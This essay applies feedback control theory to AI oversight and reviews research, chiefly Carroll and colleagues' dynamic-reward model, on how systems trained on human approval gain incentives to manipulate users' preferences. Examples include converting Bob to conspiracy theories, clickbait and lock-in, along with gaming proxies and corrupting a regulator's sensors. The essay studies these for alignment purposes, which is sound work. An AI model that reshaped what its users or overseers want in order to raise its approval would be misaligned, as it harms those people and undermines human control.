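# When a Controlled System Changes Its Controllers' Goals

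## Feedback control and the source of its goals

Feedback control holds a quantity near a chosen value. A controller measures the quantity, compares the measurement with the chosen value and acts to reduce the difference. Thermostats and autopilots work this way, as does the human body when it keeps its temperature near 37 degrees. Textbooks mostly assume that the controlled system cannot alter the chosen value, just as a room cannot change the setting on its thermostat. But some controlled systems can. A recommender system, the software that picks the next video or article for a user, may shape the tastes by which that user judges its picks. Artificial intelligence (AI) as a whole may shape the public opinion that determines how governments regulate AI. Comparing these cases with the ordinary one, and with the usual accounts of where a controller's goals come from, best shows what is unusual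 about them.

The general study of control is called cybernetics. The mathematician Norbert Wiener took the name in the 1940s from the Greek word for steersman, and used it to mean a science of "control and communication in the animal and machine". His book *The Human Use of Human Beings* extended the idea from engineering to society.

### The parts of a control loop

When someone sets a house thermostat to 20 degrees, that setting is the *reference value*, or setpoint. If the thermometer, which is the *sensor*, reads 18, the thermostat *compares* the two numbers, finds an error of two degrees and *acts* by switching on the boiler. As the room warms, the error shrinks until the thermostat switches the boiler off. The thermostat and boiler together form the *controller*, and the room is the *controlled system*. The arrangement is a loop because the sensor measures the result of each action,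 and that measurement guides the next action. The feedback is negative because the action opposes the error. Positive feedback would add to the error, as if the boiler burned harder the hotter the room became.

Cold nights, open windows and a crowd of guests all disturb the temperature. The thermostat needs no information about them, since it responds only to the temperature reading. William T. Powers, who spent decades bringing control theory into psychology, described this kind of loop in general form in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), using two equations that hold at the same time. The controller's output depends on what it senses, and what it senses depends on its own output plus all outside disturbances.

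A simple linear version shows what follows. Let r be the reference value and d the temperature the room would have without heating, and suppose the heater adds G degrees for every degree of error. The room then settles at the temperature T for which

T = d + G(r − T), or T = (G·r + d) / (1 + G).

With G = 9, r = 20 and d = 10, the room settles at 19 degrees. A cold spell that lowers d by ten degrees cools the room by only one degree, while turning the dial up by ten degrees warms it by nine. A stronger heater widens this gap. With G = 99, the same cold spell cools the room by 0.1 degrees and the same turn of the dial warms it by 9.9.

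Good control protects the outcome from nearly everything except a faulty sensor and a change in the reference value. Nothing in the loop checks whether the reference value is right, so a better controller reproduces a mistaken setting more exactly. If a nursery's thermostat is set to 35 degrees, a good controller will make the room dangerously hot and keep the error close to zero.

### Who sets the reference value

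In engineering, a user outside the loop sets the reference value. Wiener's 1948 diagram of a control system shows this value as an arrow labeled "input", coming in from the left. Powers thought this label had misled a generation of life scientists, who took the arrow for a stimulus to the senses. Engineers draw the reference as an input because they build the machine for somebody else to operate. In an animal, processes inside the organism set the reference signals. Powers also called a natural reference signal a "purpose".

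This is the core of perceptual control theory, which Powers, Clark and McFarland first set out, after about six years of work, in *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (1960). The theory holds that people vary what they do to keep what they perceive close to an inner reference. Powers denied that it was merely an analogy with machines, since the engineers of the 1930s had to study human operators before they could build devices to imitate them. For instance, they studied what an operator did when adjusting a meter reading to hold acidity at a given level.

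An observer can easily overlook the inner reference, as a standard laboratory task shows. The subject moves a control to keep a cursor beside a mark on a screen while the apparatus pushes the cursor about. The experimenter counts any gap between cursor and mark as error. But the subject could decide to hold the cursor a little to one side, as a navigator may hold the compass reading a few degrees off to allow for the deviation of magnetic north, and for that subject the gap is not an error. Powers wrote that the experimenter's only remedy is to stop and "persuade the subject to reset his inner reference signal".

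Powers also held that nobody can reach natural reference signals from outside. The tracking task suggests a narrower claim, that nobody can set a person's reference directly, because instruction and demonstration do change it whenever a subject agrees to take part. An observer also cannot see a person's reference directly, and has to infer it by disturbing something and watching which state the person works to restore.

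In *Living Control Systems*, Powers (1989) proposes that the inner references come mostly from other loops, with each loop acting by setting the goal of the one below it. A driver who wants to arrive by noon compares the clock with the distance left and chooses a higher speed. That speed is the reference for a lower loop, which compares it with the speedometer and raises the target pressure on the pedal. A still lower loop works the muscles until the pressure is right. The engineer's answer also fits this scheme, since the user who turns up the thermostat is a higher loop that controls comfort by setting the dial.

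No higher loop can set the highest reference in the hierarchy, so Powers proposed a different kind of process for the top, called reorganization. When vital bodily quantities stay away from their inherited levels, the nervous system changes its own connections, more or less by trial and error, until the error shrinks. Evolution explains the inherited levels, because creatures with unsuitable ones left fewer descendants. But evolution itself may have no goal or ultimate purpose, as Gary Cziko writes in *The Things We Do*. Evolution may therefore explain why a creature has the goals it has, but it gives no reason to think they are the right ones. It hardly explains a state's goals at all, since a state has no inherited levels to maintain, such as a body temperature.

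### Seeking a goal and changing it

Karl Deutsch, a political scientist from Prague, studied the problem in governments. He became friends with Wiener at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Taylor and Russett (2020), in *Karl W. Deutsch*, report that Wiener visited his home every Sunday. Deutsch's main theoretical work, *The Nerves of Government* (1963), treats government as a problem of steering more than of power, and steering as a problem of communication. Seibel (2012), in *Berechnendes Regieren*, describes the book's central feedback loop. Receptors bring the government information about the world. A decision centre compares this with memories of past events and successes, then issues instructions. The results flow back to the receptors, so the government can check how well it did.

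Deutsch distinguished feedback that seeks a goal from feedback that changes it. *Cibernetica e ordine sociale* (Carradore, 2013) explains that a fixed goal, such as reaching a point in space, requires only simple learning, for which negative feedback suffices. In political life the goal more often changes over time, which requires complex learning that combines negative and positive feedback. A thermostat uses feedback to seek a set temperature, while a householder who looks at a month's heating bills and decides that 18 degrees will do is using the results of earlier control to change the goal. The idea goes back at least to *Mechanism, Organism, and Society* (Deutsch, 1951), which discusses only negative feedback in its main text but mentions "goal changing feedbacks" in a footnote on Faust.

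Pursuing a moving target is different from changing goals. An anti-aircraft gun that follows a plane keeps the same goal however the plane turns. Deutsch had four measures for how well a system copes with a moving target: its lag behind the target, the size of its corrections, the amount and speed of the target's movement, and the lead, meaning how far ahead of the latest signals the system can predict the target's position. A system could do well on all four without ever changing its goal.

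Goal change deserves suspicion as well as praise because a controller can eliminate the error, r − T, either by bringing the controlled variable T to the goal r or by moving the goal to T. For example, a government that has promised full employment can find people work, or it can decide that a higher rate of unemployment counts as full employment.

Deutsch nevertheless counted the ability to change goals as a strength. In *The Power of Networks*, Alker lists it among Deutsch's measures of a political system's growth. Deutsch valued it partly because of how he defined power, which Carradore quotes as being able to afford not to learn. A powerful state can make its surroundings give way instead of changing its own goals. According to Seibel, Deutsch thought that too much power could make a government less sensitive to its environment, and that one could write the history of revolutions as a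 history of governments with poor internal intelligence.

Goals that can change still need some order of priority. Deutsch ranked purposes in four grades, from lowest to highest: immediate satisfaction, self-preservation, preservation of the group, and preservation of goal-seeking itself. The highest purpose is therefore the capacity to keep having and revising aims, rather than any particular aim. That capacity requires some self-inspection. In *Political Self-awareness, Autonomy, and Sovereignty*, a chapter of the same book, Deutsch (1966) treats goals as images that a system stores and later applies to its behaviour, and distinguishes messages about outside events from messages about other messages. The second kind would let a government examine a stored goal as well as pursue it.

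Seibel objects that the scheme does not settle what a government should aim at, since the only demand that follows from the theory is to keep and extend the capacity to learn. On Seibel's account, most cybernetic designs for government failed because society had never agreed how to define such coordinates as happiness or prosperity, or where to set them. The objection holds, because Deutsch's distinction separates two uses of feedback but does not supply a reference value or identify who or what changed one.

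### The social loop for AI

When a society tries to control AI, the parts of the feedback loop are spread across many people and offices. Suppose most people in a country want no AI to help anyone build a biological weapon.

At the top, the public is the controller. Its reference value is what people want from AI, including how much risk they will accept for its benefits. They compare this with what they see and hear of AI, and they act by voting, campaigning, complaining or refusing to buy.

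The next controllers are legislatures and ministries, whose reference value is the public's aim as expressed through elections, surveys and pressure groups. They compare existing law with that aim and act by writing rules. A workable rule needs a number that the public's aim doesn't contain. For example, a rule might forbid firms to release a model that gives usable help with more than one in a thousand dangerous requests in an agreed test. Deutsch wrote of a "creative intelligence function", the ability to invent and carry out fundamentally new policies for new conditions, and Powell (1985), in *An Analysis of Congressional Process*, used that idea as the starting point for a computer model of the US Congress. Choosing the test and the number is an example of this function, and two honest legislatures serving the same public could choose differently.

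The regulator's reference value is the threshold of one in a thousand, and its sensor is the test. The regulator compares the test result with the threshold and, if a model gives usable help with four requests in a thousand, blocks the release or orders changes. News of the result travels back to the legislature and the public, along with people's own experience of the models in use.

This is a hierarchy like the one Powers described, in which each level acts by setting the reference of the level below. But Powers' loops all belong to one organism, whereas here each level has its own people with their own interests, so an aim can change on the way down. The Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback* argues that in public agencies generally, political power can distort the feedback loop, and that better communication, though necessary, does not ensure that the views of the people affected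 enter into the goals of governance.

A regulator can therefore report perfect compliance with a threshold that misses what the public wanted. Correction has to come from a higher level, and in a democracy the highest level is the public's own aims. If AI changes those aims, an effect known as reference influence, the levels below will tend to follow the new aims, as a room's temperature follows the thermostat setting. Whether the public then still controls AI is a separate and disputed question.

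### A model, a firm or a sector

"AI" in this loop can mean a model, the firm that makes it, or the whole AI sector, and the loop differs with each.

A *model* is a trained program, such as the one behind a chatbot. Its reference value is a standard of behaviour, like the threshold of one in a thousand. Regulators can measure the model's behaviour fairly directly by running the test again, and the remedy is to retrain the model or withhold it.

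When the *firm* is the controlled system, the reference value is a set of duties to test the model before release, report accidents and guard the model against theft. The regulator measures compliance through audits and inspections and acts through fines or licences. The firm is also the controller of its own models, and in that role it has its own reference values, including sales, which may not match the public's.

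The *sector* includes all the firms and models, plus the data centres, the investors and the businesses that rely on them. Its reference values concern totals, such as how many job losses the public will accept or how far hospitals and schools should depend on AI. Governments act on the sector through taxes, subsidies and general law, because nobody can give it orders. Controlling each part also does not guarantee control of the whole. For example, every car in a city can pass its emissions test while the air gets worse because the number of cars keeps growing.

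Models, firms and sectors also differ in how they could affect the public's aims. A model can do so in conversation with its users. A firm can lobby, advertise and pay for research. A sector can change what people want, without anyone intending it, when their jobs and savings come to depend on it. An experiment in which a chatbot shifts its users' opinions is therefore evidence about models. It isn't evidence about lobbying, which tobacco and oil companies did without AI, or about how a large, profitable industry affects its country's politics.

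## What it means for a controlled system to change its controller's goals

AI could change what the public wants from it through conversation, lobbying or economic dependence. A counterfactual definition covers all three because it doesn't specify how the change happens. A controlled system has *reference influence* over its controller if the controller's reference value would have been different had the system behaved differently.

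Suppose the residents of a town want a quiet high street and set noise limits for its bars. Ten years later, they prefer a lively street and have relaxed the limits. The bars had reference influence if the residents would still want quiet had the bars been quieter. If the residents' taste changed only because a new university brought in thousands of students, the bars had no reference influence, even though the residents' goal changed just as much.

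A system influences people's goals when those goals differ from what they would otherwise have been, so a goal that stays the same can also result from influence. A teenager who would have tired of prank videos by sixteen may still want them at twenty because a recommender offered little else. Any claim of influence therefore needs to state what it is comparing against. The usual choice is the no-influence baseline, which is how people's goals would have developed if the system had not acted.

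The definition requires neither intention nor harm. A house has no intentions, but it can still influence the temperature its owner aims for. An owner who lowers the thermostat from 20 to 18 degrees after seeing the heating bills might have kept it at 20 in a better insulated house. Much ordinary learning from results therefore counts as reference influence, and the definition does not settle whether a particular change is legitimate.

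Powers' claim that nobody can directly change a person's references from outside still allows for indirect influence. In *Social Control* (Bourbon, Cziko and colleagues, 1992), an e-mail discussion among members of Powers' circle, Gary Cziko makes the same claim. But he adds that growing up in a particular society presents people with problems that may lead them to reorganize themselves in ways that usually suit their culture. If a person would have had different goals had they grown up elsewhere, their society influenced their goals without directly changing them.

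### Influence elsewhere in the loop

A controlled system can also defeat its controller without changing the controller's goal. It may corrupt the sensor, game a proxy measure, resist the controller's action, or bribe the person who carries it out. These cases need different remedies from reference influence.

A corrupted sensor gives a false reading. Rick Marken, who also contributed to the discussion published by Bourbon and colleagues, describes a thermostat that senses heat through a metal strip. If someone replaces the strip with one that produces a different voltage at the same heat, the thermostat still holds the voltage at its reference, but the room becomes hotter or colder. Similarly, a firm that cheats in a safety test gives its regulator a false reading. Once the regulator learns the true result, it can act on its old standard. If the firm had instead used reference influence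 to change that standard, the true result might not trouble the regulator.

Resistance changes neither the reading nor the goal. Marken describes an employer who insists on one way of working and an employee who does not want to work that way. They come into conflict, which more force or a compromise might end. The psychologist B. F. Skinner called the training of a pigeon "reciprocal control", because the pigeon's behaviour also governs what the trainer does. Marken accepts the idea only where the two sides cooperate or control different things, as when the trainer controls the rate of pecking and the pigeon controls its supply of food. Even then, the pigeon changes what the trainer does but not the trainer's target. If a trainer who wanted a hundred pecks a minute came to want only sixty, the pigeon would have had reference influence.

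A proxy is a measure that stands in for the real goal, and gaming it improves the measure without serving the goal. For example, Donella Meadows (1991) reports that US authorities closed ocean beaches or warned swimmers away from them at least 1,400 times in one summer because of pollution. New York declared 311 closings and Maryland none, but Maryland's water was not necessarily cleaner, since the state did not close beaches. A state could improve its record by doing the same, without reducing the sewage in its water. The remedy is a better measure, such as a test of the water.

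Bribery changes a regulator's actions. An inspector who takes money to pass an unsafe factory still knows what the safety rule requires, and already wanted money. If the payments stop, so does the reason to pass the factory. Legal pressure can have a similar effect. Meadows notes in *Thinking in Systems* that very big companies can gain the power to weaken the administration of antitrust laws. The aim of those laws may stay the same while enforcement weakens. In contrast, an inspector who spends years among factory managers and sincerely comes to think the rule too strict has a reason to pass the factory that doesn't depend on payment.

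Any of these can become reference influence over time. In the beach case, someone had proposed a national standard for when to close a beach. Meadows objected that people who would once have been outraged by any sewage were now asking only for a uniform warning.

### A goal that moves towards the result

The following model is the author's own illustration, with invented numbers. Let x be the noise on the high street and r the noise that residents will accept, in arbitrary units. From one step to the next they change as follows, where x′ and r′ are the new values:

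x′ = x + k(r − x) + d

r′ = r + a(x − r)

The first line is ordinary control. The town closes a share k of the gap at each step, while a steady outside push d, such as growing demand for late bars, adds noise. The second line is reference influence. Residents' tolerance moves a share a of the way towards the noise they hear. Let k = 0.3 and a = 0.1.

With no push (d = 0), the noise level starts at 30 and the goal at 20. After one step the noise is 27 and the goal is 21, so the gap has shrunk from 10 to 6. It keeps shrinking by 40 per cent a step until both settle at 22.5. The noise moves three times as fast as the goal, so it covers 7.5 of the original 10 units and the goal covers the other 2.5. The error falls to zero, although the noise is still 2.5 above the town's original goal. An official who watched only the error would see faster progress than with a fixed goal, where the gap shrinks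 by 30 per cent a step.

A steady push of d = 0.2 makes matters worse. The gap settles at 0.5, where the town's action and the residents' growing tolerance together offset the push. But that gap also raises the goal by 0.05 at every step, and the noise rises with it. After a thousand steps, both have climbed about 50 units and the gap is still 0.5. If the residents had held their goal fixed, the measured error would have been larger, with the gap settling at 0.67, but the noise would have stopped rising.

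The drift stops if an *anchor* pulls the goal back. An anchor is a source of goals that the controlled system cannot easily change, such as a written standard that residents still respect. Suppose that at each step the anchor closes 2 per cent of the distance between the goal, r, and its initial value. The goal then settles 3.3 units above where it began.

| Under a steady push of 0.2 | Final gap between noise and goal | Final shift in the goal | Final distance of noise from the original goal |
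|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Moving goal, no anchor | 0.5 | no limit | no limit |
| Moving goal with anchor | 0.67 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

With the anchor, the final error is the same as with a fixed goal, but the noise is six times as far from what residents first wanted. The town would need a record of the original goal to tell the two situations apart.

The model is crude because its rates never change and goals respond only to the state of the street. A persuasive bar owner could change the residents' goal directly, and the noise would follow. People may also react against what they experience. With a = −0.1 and no push, the residents grow stricter as they hear more noise, and the noise and their goal both settle at 15. This is also reference influence, even though the bars would not want this result.

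A controller also needs less effort when its goal gives way. In the model, the town's corrective action falls from 0.2 to 0.15 per step. In *Variable setpoint as a relaxing component in physiological control*, Risvoll, Thorsen and colleagues (2017) found a similar result when they modelled chemical regulation in the body. Controllers whose target for a substance shifted with the size of the disturbance needed less control action than those with a fixed target. The researchers suggest that evolution may have favoured this arrangement, and they use it to explain how sodium in the blood varies with salt intake.

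Their work also raises a problem for the definition. The same equations can describe a body that keeps missing a fixed target or one that keeps hitting a variable target, and the sodium level is the same either way. So outcomes alone may not show whether a goal changed. For people and governments, there is other evidence, such as laws, survey answers and what they do when they can have the old goal without giving anything up.

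### Eroding goals and shifting baselines

Researchers in system dynamics, which simulates organisations as networks of feedback loops, have studied moving goals for decades, calling them eroding, drifting or floating goals. *Drifting Goals* (2016), by isee systems, traces the formal statement of the pattern to Peter Senge's *The Fifth Discipline* (1990), and John Sterman's later work also covers it.

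In *Thinking in Systems*, Meadows explains the pattern as two competing feedback loops. One compares performance with a standard and acts on any shortfall. In the other, the standard follows perceived performance, which is biased downward because people remember the worst results and dismiss the best as flukes. A bad year lowers the standard, which reduces effort and makes another bad year more likely. A sudden collapse would provoke a reaction, but during a slow decline people can forget how good things used to be. Meadows' own jogging target fell from six miles to four, then two, then none.

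Her remedies are to keep the standard absolute or to set it by the best past performance. An absolute standard removes reference influence, as setting a = 0 does in the model. A standard based on the best past performance keeps the influence but allows it only to raise the standard. Lowering a goal is not always a mistake, as The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* points out, but closing the gap this way also removes the pressure to improve.

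Barlas and Yasarcan (2007) simulated this idea in *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*. Managers announce a goal, but the staff work towards an implicit goal of their own, which at first equals the announced one. Over time the staff come to judge what they can do by their average past performance, and the implicit goal moves towards that average. If the average goes back far enough, the implicit goal can fall below current performance. The improvement programme then fails, although nobody has withdrawn the official goal.

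In another version, the staff give equal weight to the announced goal and to past performance. Their own goal erodes at first, then recovers fully. The announced goal acts as an anchor, and it works better than the one on the high street because the simulated staff also estimate how fast performance decays and make up the loss, so the anchor has no steady push to resist. Barlas and Yasarcan regard this guaranteed recovery as a weakness of the model, since real projects have deadlines and people who expect to miss one may stop believing in the goal. They therefore added a 200-day time limit and the frustration it causes.

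Ecologists study a similar change across generations, called shifting baseline syndrome. People take the environment they grew up with as normal, so each generation may accept a poorer one than the last. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared people of different ages or lengths of experience. Of the 77 measures of perception in these studies, 64 pointed clearly one way or the other. In 55 of those, older people had the higher baseline, meaning that they remembered a richer environment or noticed more decline. In Italy, for example, the youngest fishers named over 80 per cent fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest.

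This is good evidence that perceptions differ by age in many places, but weaker evidence of reference influence. The review counted the direction of each result, ignoring its size and statistical significance, and the studies scored an average of 2 out of 5 for quality. Most of them sampled fishers, farmers and others who live directly off natural resources. Older people may also remember the past as better than it was. Above all, a baseline is a belief about what is normal, which is different from a goal. Soga and Gaston left out studies that measured only support for environmental action, so their count cannot show that lower baselines led people to want less. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* does make that link, warning that the syndrome can reduce how much recovery a society wants.

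With shifting baselines, a public can change its goal without any member changing their mind, because people who remember the old conditions die and people who never saw them take their place. The organisational models lack this mechanism. A survey that followed the same individuals for thirty years could miss the change entirely.

### Fever, a changed teacher and a cold house

The body's temperature control still works well during a fever, but with a different target. Mohiyeddini and Kamel-ElSayed (2026) describe the steps in *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction*. When immune cells encounter bacteria, they release signalling proteins called cytokines. These act on the hypothalamus, the part of the brain that regulates temperature, and raise its target from 37 degrees to, say, 39. The patient now feels cold at 37 degrees, shivers and looks for blankets. Once the body reaches 39,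 the shivering stops.

If the controlled system is the patient's body, including the infected tissue, this is reference influence, because the target would have stayed at 37 degrees without the infection. Yet the change can save the patient's life. In *Conserved Fever Pathways across Vertebrates*, Rakus, Ronsmans and colleagues (2017) infected carp with a herpesvirus. Carp cannot generate their own fever, but they can swim somewhere warmer. All the infected fish kept in a tank at 24 degrees died. Others could move between connected chambers at 24, 28 and 32 degrees. They gathered in the warmest chamber about a week after infection, returned to their usual places by day 13, and all survived.

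Whether the new target helps depends on the infection. The University of Glasgow's *Bird flu viruses are resistant to fever* (2025) reports that warming mice by two degrees turned a lethal infection with a human flu virus into a mild illness, but viruses with a bird-flu version of one gene still made the mice severely ill. Mice do not usually develop a fever from flu, so the researchers warmed their surroundings. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a higher temperature, not how the body sets one.

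A fever changes the body's temperature target but not its goal of fighting the infection, much as Powers' driver speeds up to arrive by noon. A claim of reference influence must therefore specify which goal changed, as the carp virus shows. The virus carries a gene for a decoy protein that soaks up one of the cytokines. When Rakus and colleagues deleted this gene, the fish moved to the warmest chamber two days earlier and the amount of virus fell faster. The decoy corrupts a signal that the immune response relies on, which keeps the fish's preferred temperature low for longer. Sensor corruption in a higher loop can therefore be reference influence in the loop below.

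Chronic stress can move a target in a harmful direction. According to Mohiyeddini and Kamel-ElSayed, the system that releases the stress hormone cortisol may reset to a higher baseline, which the body then defends as though it were appropriate.

Some physiologists doubt that the body has a single temperature target. *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* describes a theory in which responses such as sweating and shivering belong to independent loops, and nothing compares an overall temperature with a set point. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* treats the threshold at which each response begins as a separate set point. If that is right, a fever shifts several thresholds, and the definition applies to each one. Similarly, a public's "goal" for AI may be only a balance among many people's separate limits.

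A teacher's standards can change for different reasons. One teacher wants every essay to follow a fixed plan, then reads one that is better for ignoring it, and now asks the class for a sound argument in any order. Another teacher gets so much careless work from one pupil that a legible page comes to seem good enough. Both pupils had reference influence, because each teacher would have kept the old standard with a different pupil. The gap between the work and the standard narrowed in both cases, so anyone who approves of one change and regrets the other needs some other reason, such as that the first teacher learned something about essays and the second gave up.

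The hardest case to classify may be a cold house whose owner turns down the thermostat. The owner wants 20 degrees, but the house loses so much heat that it rarely gets above 17, and after three winters the owner sets the dial to 17. The new setting doesn't show whether the owner's goal has changed. The owner may now want 17 degrees, like the frog in The Systems Thinker's *Drifting Goals*, whose desired temperature rises as the water warms, or may still want 20 but be tired of paying to run a boiler all day without reaching it.

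Heating the house to 20 degrees for a week, at no extra cost to the owner, would help to show whether the owner's goal had changed or the owner had merely given up on 20 degrees. An owner who had given up would enjoy the warmth, while one whose goal had changed would open a window. Opening a window would still leave some doubt about which goal had changed, because the owner's body may have adapted until 17 degrees feels as 20 once did. In that case, the owner's goal for the temperature of the house would have changed, but the goal of feeling comfortable would have stayed the same.

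## Why systems trained on human approval can gain by changing what people want

A draughty house may change the temperature its owner aims for, but nobody built it to have that effect. Training on human approval, by contrast, can favour systems that change what people want. Developers of chatbots and recommenders often score the software by clicks, viewing time or thumbs-up ratings, then adjust it to repeat whatever raised the score. Better service raises the score, but so does changing users in ways that make them easier to please.

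### A decision process in which the judge can change

The standard mathematical model for this kind of training is the Markov decision process. It has a set of *states* the world can be in and a set of *actions* the system can take. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function scores each step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, called the *horizon*. The reward function is fixed, like the reference value in textbook control theory, which the controlled system cannot alter.

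*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the reward function is fixed. Its Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) adds a set of *cognitive states* for the person the system serves. A cognitive state, written θ, includes anything that affects how the person evaluates outcomes, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the transition function gives the probability of the next θ as well as the next state of the world. An action can therefore change both the outcome and how the person evaluates it.

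In a DR-MDP, θ takes the place of the reference value, but it can reflect what a person believes as well as what they want. If a chatbot convinces a traveller that a storm is coming, the traveller will rate the same flight lower, even though they still want a safe trip. In control terms, the chatbot has corrupted a sensor. A DR-MDP may represent this as a change of reward function, because the usual methods of learning what people want do not separate wants from beliefs.

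Carroll and colleagues define the no-influence baseline as the probability distribution of the person's cognitive states over time under an *inaction policy*, which always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. Side effects count as influence, so an objective can create an influence incentive even if nothing in the system represents the person's mind.

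The model also covers cases where a person's possible future selves would disagree about what the system should do. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the central example, an AI system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing lets him return to his original state. Bob's scores depend on which state he is in:

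| | Score for showing conspiracy theories | Score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the training objective adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, as a recommender adds up clicks. Bob gives the first conspiracy video −100 points, but it changes what he wants, so he gives each later one 100. Over H steps, constant influence scores −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2), while constant inaction scores 10H. Inaction scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but influence scores higher over three steps (100 to 30) and ten steps (800 to 100). For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy always influences Bob.

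It is also unclear which outcome in the example is better, because Bob's scores change. The original Bob would score three steps of conspiracy theories at −300 and three steps of inaction at 30, while the converted Bob would score them at 300 and −300.

Even if the numbers are right, the objective can be defended on the grounds that Bob is better off converted only if 100 points from the original Bob equal 100 from the converted Bob. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could establish such a common scale. The original Bob could protect himself by making his objection larger as the horizon grows, but the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could continue this way indefinitely.

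In another example from the paper, influence is harder to defend. A person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, the same person scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50 and constant influence earns 180, because the influenced person scores both options higher. The objective therefore favours influence, even though the person prefers inaction both before and after being influenced.

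However, the scores alone are not enough to show that influence is wrong. Carroll and colleagues use the same scores for another example, in which an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge Diana to exercise while she is tired and scrolling on her couch. She dislikes the nudge, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants nudges even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would approve of the trainer and condemn the conspiracy videos, but no formula that uses only these scores can separate the two cases, because they are mathematically identical.

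### Long and short horizons

In Bob's case, influence becomes worthwhile only after the second step, which suggests that a longer horizon favors influence. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a finite, deterministic setting with two reward functions, where a particular action permanently switches the person from the original function to the other. Suppose the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the switch, as the changed person scores it, than it could ever earn from the original person. Then, for any long enough horizon, every best policy makes the switch, because changing the person sacrifices a fixed amount of reward while the advantage grows with every further step.

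The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, because he can change back. It also does not give the horizon length at which the incentive appears. But its main condition is weak, requiring only that some reachable version of the person would be more satisfied on average.

Shortening a system's planning horizon removes its reason to invest in changing people, but this is an inadequate fix because the system may then mislead them for an immediate gain. In the clickbait example, a recommender can offer news or a misleading headline. The headline earns a higher score at once but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later scores. A system that looks only one step ahead picks the headline, while one that repeatedly plans two or more steps ahead keeps to the news because it accounts for the later drop in scores. YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons included avoiding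 clickbait.

A longer horizon can thus remove one kind of influence and introduce another. It also makes new kinds possible, since a system trained over five steps cannot learn a method of persuasion that takes fifty. A developer who lengthens the horizon to remove clickbait could give the system time to learn to build habits in its users.

Developers may also misjudge how far ahead a system effectively plans. A recommender might always pick the single video with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session, while its developers keep retraining the predictor on the sessions its choices produce. Carroll and colleagues argue that, with accurate enough predictions, this process reaches the same policy as explicit long-horizon training, even though the recommender appears to look one step ahead.

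### Eight answers to the question of whose evaluation counts

If no horizon is safe, the objective may need to account for how people change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidate objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the person evaluates each step.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, as they are then | Converting Bob pays over three steps or more |
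| Final reward | The person at the end, judging every step | The original person has no say, so converting Bob pays even over one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, judging every step | Entrenches early goals, and may leave the later person unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Gives up on improving people's goals beyond the baseline, and can still influence them |
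| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with all influence forbidden | Forbids helpful influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Designers must decide which version is right, and the system may still move the person away from it |
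| ParetoUD (Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable) | Every version the person could become, each of whom must find the policy at least as good as inaction | One objecting version can rule out everything but inaction |

Some of these objectives resemble current practice. Recommender systems trained over many steps come close to the real-time objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on approval, people compare finished answers. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the final or the myopic objective, depending on what counts as a step. They stress that these comparisons rely on simplifying assumptions.

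The initial-reward objective can keep Bob from changing for the better, although it looks the safest because the system gains nothing from approval he gives after his opinions change. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, the best policy keeps showing him conspiracy theories and converts him again if he recovers by chance. This is *lock-in*, in which present goals become so entrenched that later, possibly better ones cannot replace them. Asking Bob again every month may not help, because a locked-in Bob will say he wants to stay as he is. Carroll and colleagues apply the term to one person using one system, while other writers use it for whole societies.

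An assistant with the same objective can also lead people to abandon the goals it is serving. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He does nothing about it, although his AI assistant could motivate him. By his initial scores, the best policy is to encourage him for as long as possible. The assistant does so and Derek becomes a poet, but he hates it and no longer wants to be one, so he scores every further step at −10.

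The example shows that loyalty to someone's original goals does not prevent influence, even though nobody deceives Derek and people do sometimes regret getting what they wanted. Judging the outcome by what Derek would have wanted without any influence gives the same result here, because he would have kept his ambition.

The eight objectives were tried on Bob, Derek, the clickbait reader and Diana.

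Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid every result that Carroll and colleagues judge undesirable. In all four cases, both lead the system to do nothing or to serve ordinary news as usual. Each of the other six objectives permits at least one kind of influence that most people would object to.

This split follows from how the objectives work. An objective that counts the preferences of only some versions of the person can favour a policy that the others would hate. If every version has a veto, so do versions who would exist only because of the system's influence. For example, the Derek who hates being a poet, whom the assistant has not yet created, can block the encouragement that the present, ambitious Derek favours.

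*Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes from ParetoUD that robustness alone makes alignment trivial unless designers add a way to evaluate changes in preferences. That is true of Bob and Diana, but not of every case. Carroll and colleagues also describe Taylor, who cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but all versions of Taylor agree that staying undecided is worst. This agreement meets ParetoUD's requirement of unanimity, so the system may help Taylor by encouraging either choice.

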